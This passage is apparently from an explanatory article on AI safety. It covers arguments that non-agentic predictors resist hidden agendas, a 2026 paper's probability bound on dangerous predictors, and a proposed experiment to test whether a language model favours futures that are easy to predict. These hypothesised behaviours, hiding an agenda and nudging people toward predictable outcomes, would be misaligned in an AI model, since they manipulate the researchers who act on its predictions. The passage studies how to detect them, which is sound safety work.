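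Defenders of non-agentic predictors have two main replies. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that explanations containing a hidden agenda are longer than honest explanations of the same data, and that their system would favour short explanations. Ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" would make an explanation 1,024 times less probable before the system considers the data.

The 2026 paper adds that serious harm would usually take many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to occur by accident. It proves that the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by the most that training could increase that share. Nobody has measured either number for a real system, but as a hypothetical example, if the share were one in a million and training could raise it a hundredfold, the chance would be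 at most one in 10,000. The proof doesn't cover harm from single honest mistakes, which have caused most of the trouble with clinical models.

### Testing language models

The case for the 2026 design rests on proofs and informal arguments. Its developers suggest that researchers could gather evidence by further training an existing language model with their method.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a simpler test that needs no new training. Researchers would tell a language model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They would then ask again, this time telling the model that they will ignore its answer. If the model predicts simpler experiments in the first case, it may be favouring futures that are easy to predict.

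The first condition is informative because many different answers could come true, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the model gives. A null result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have no such preference or might not predict that the researchers will do as they say. A difference between the conditions could also arise without such a preference, since a model might reasonably predict that people who follow its suggestions will complete simple experiments more often than complicated ones. Researchers could check for this by running the experiments the model names and recording how many they complete.
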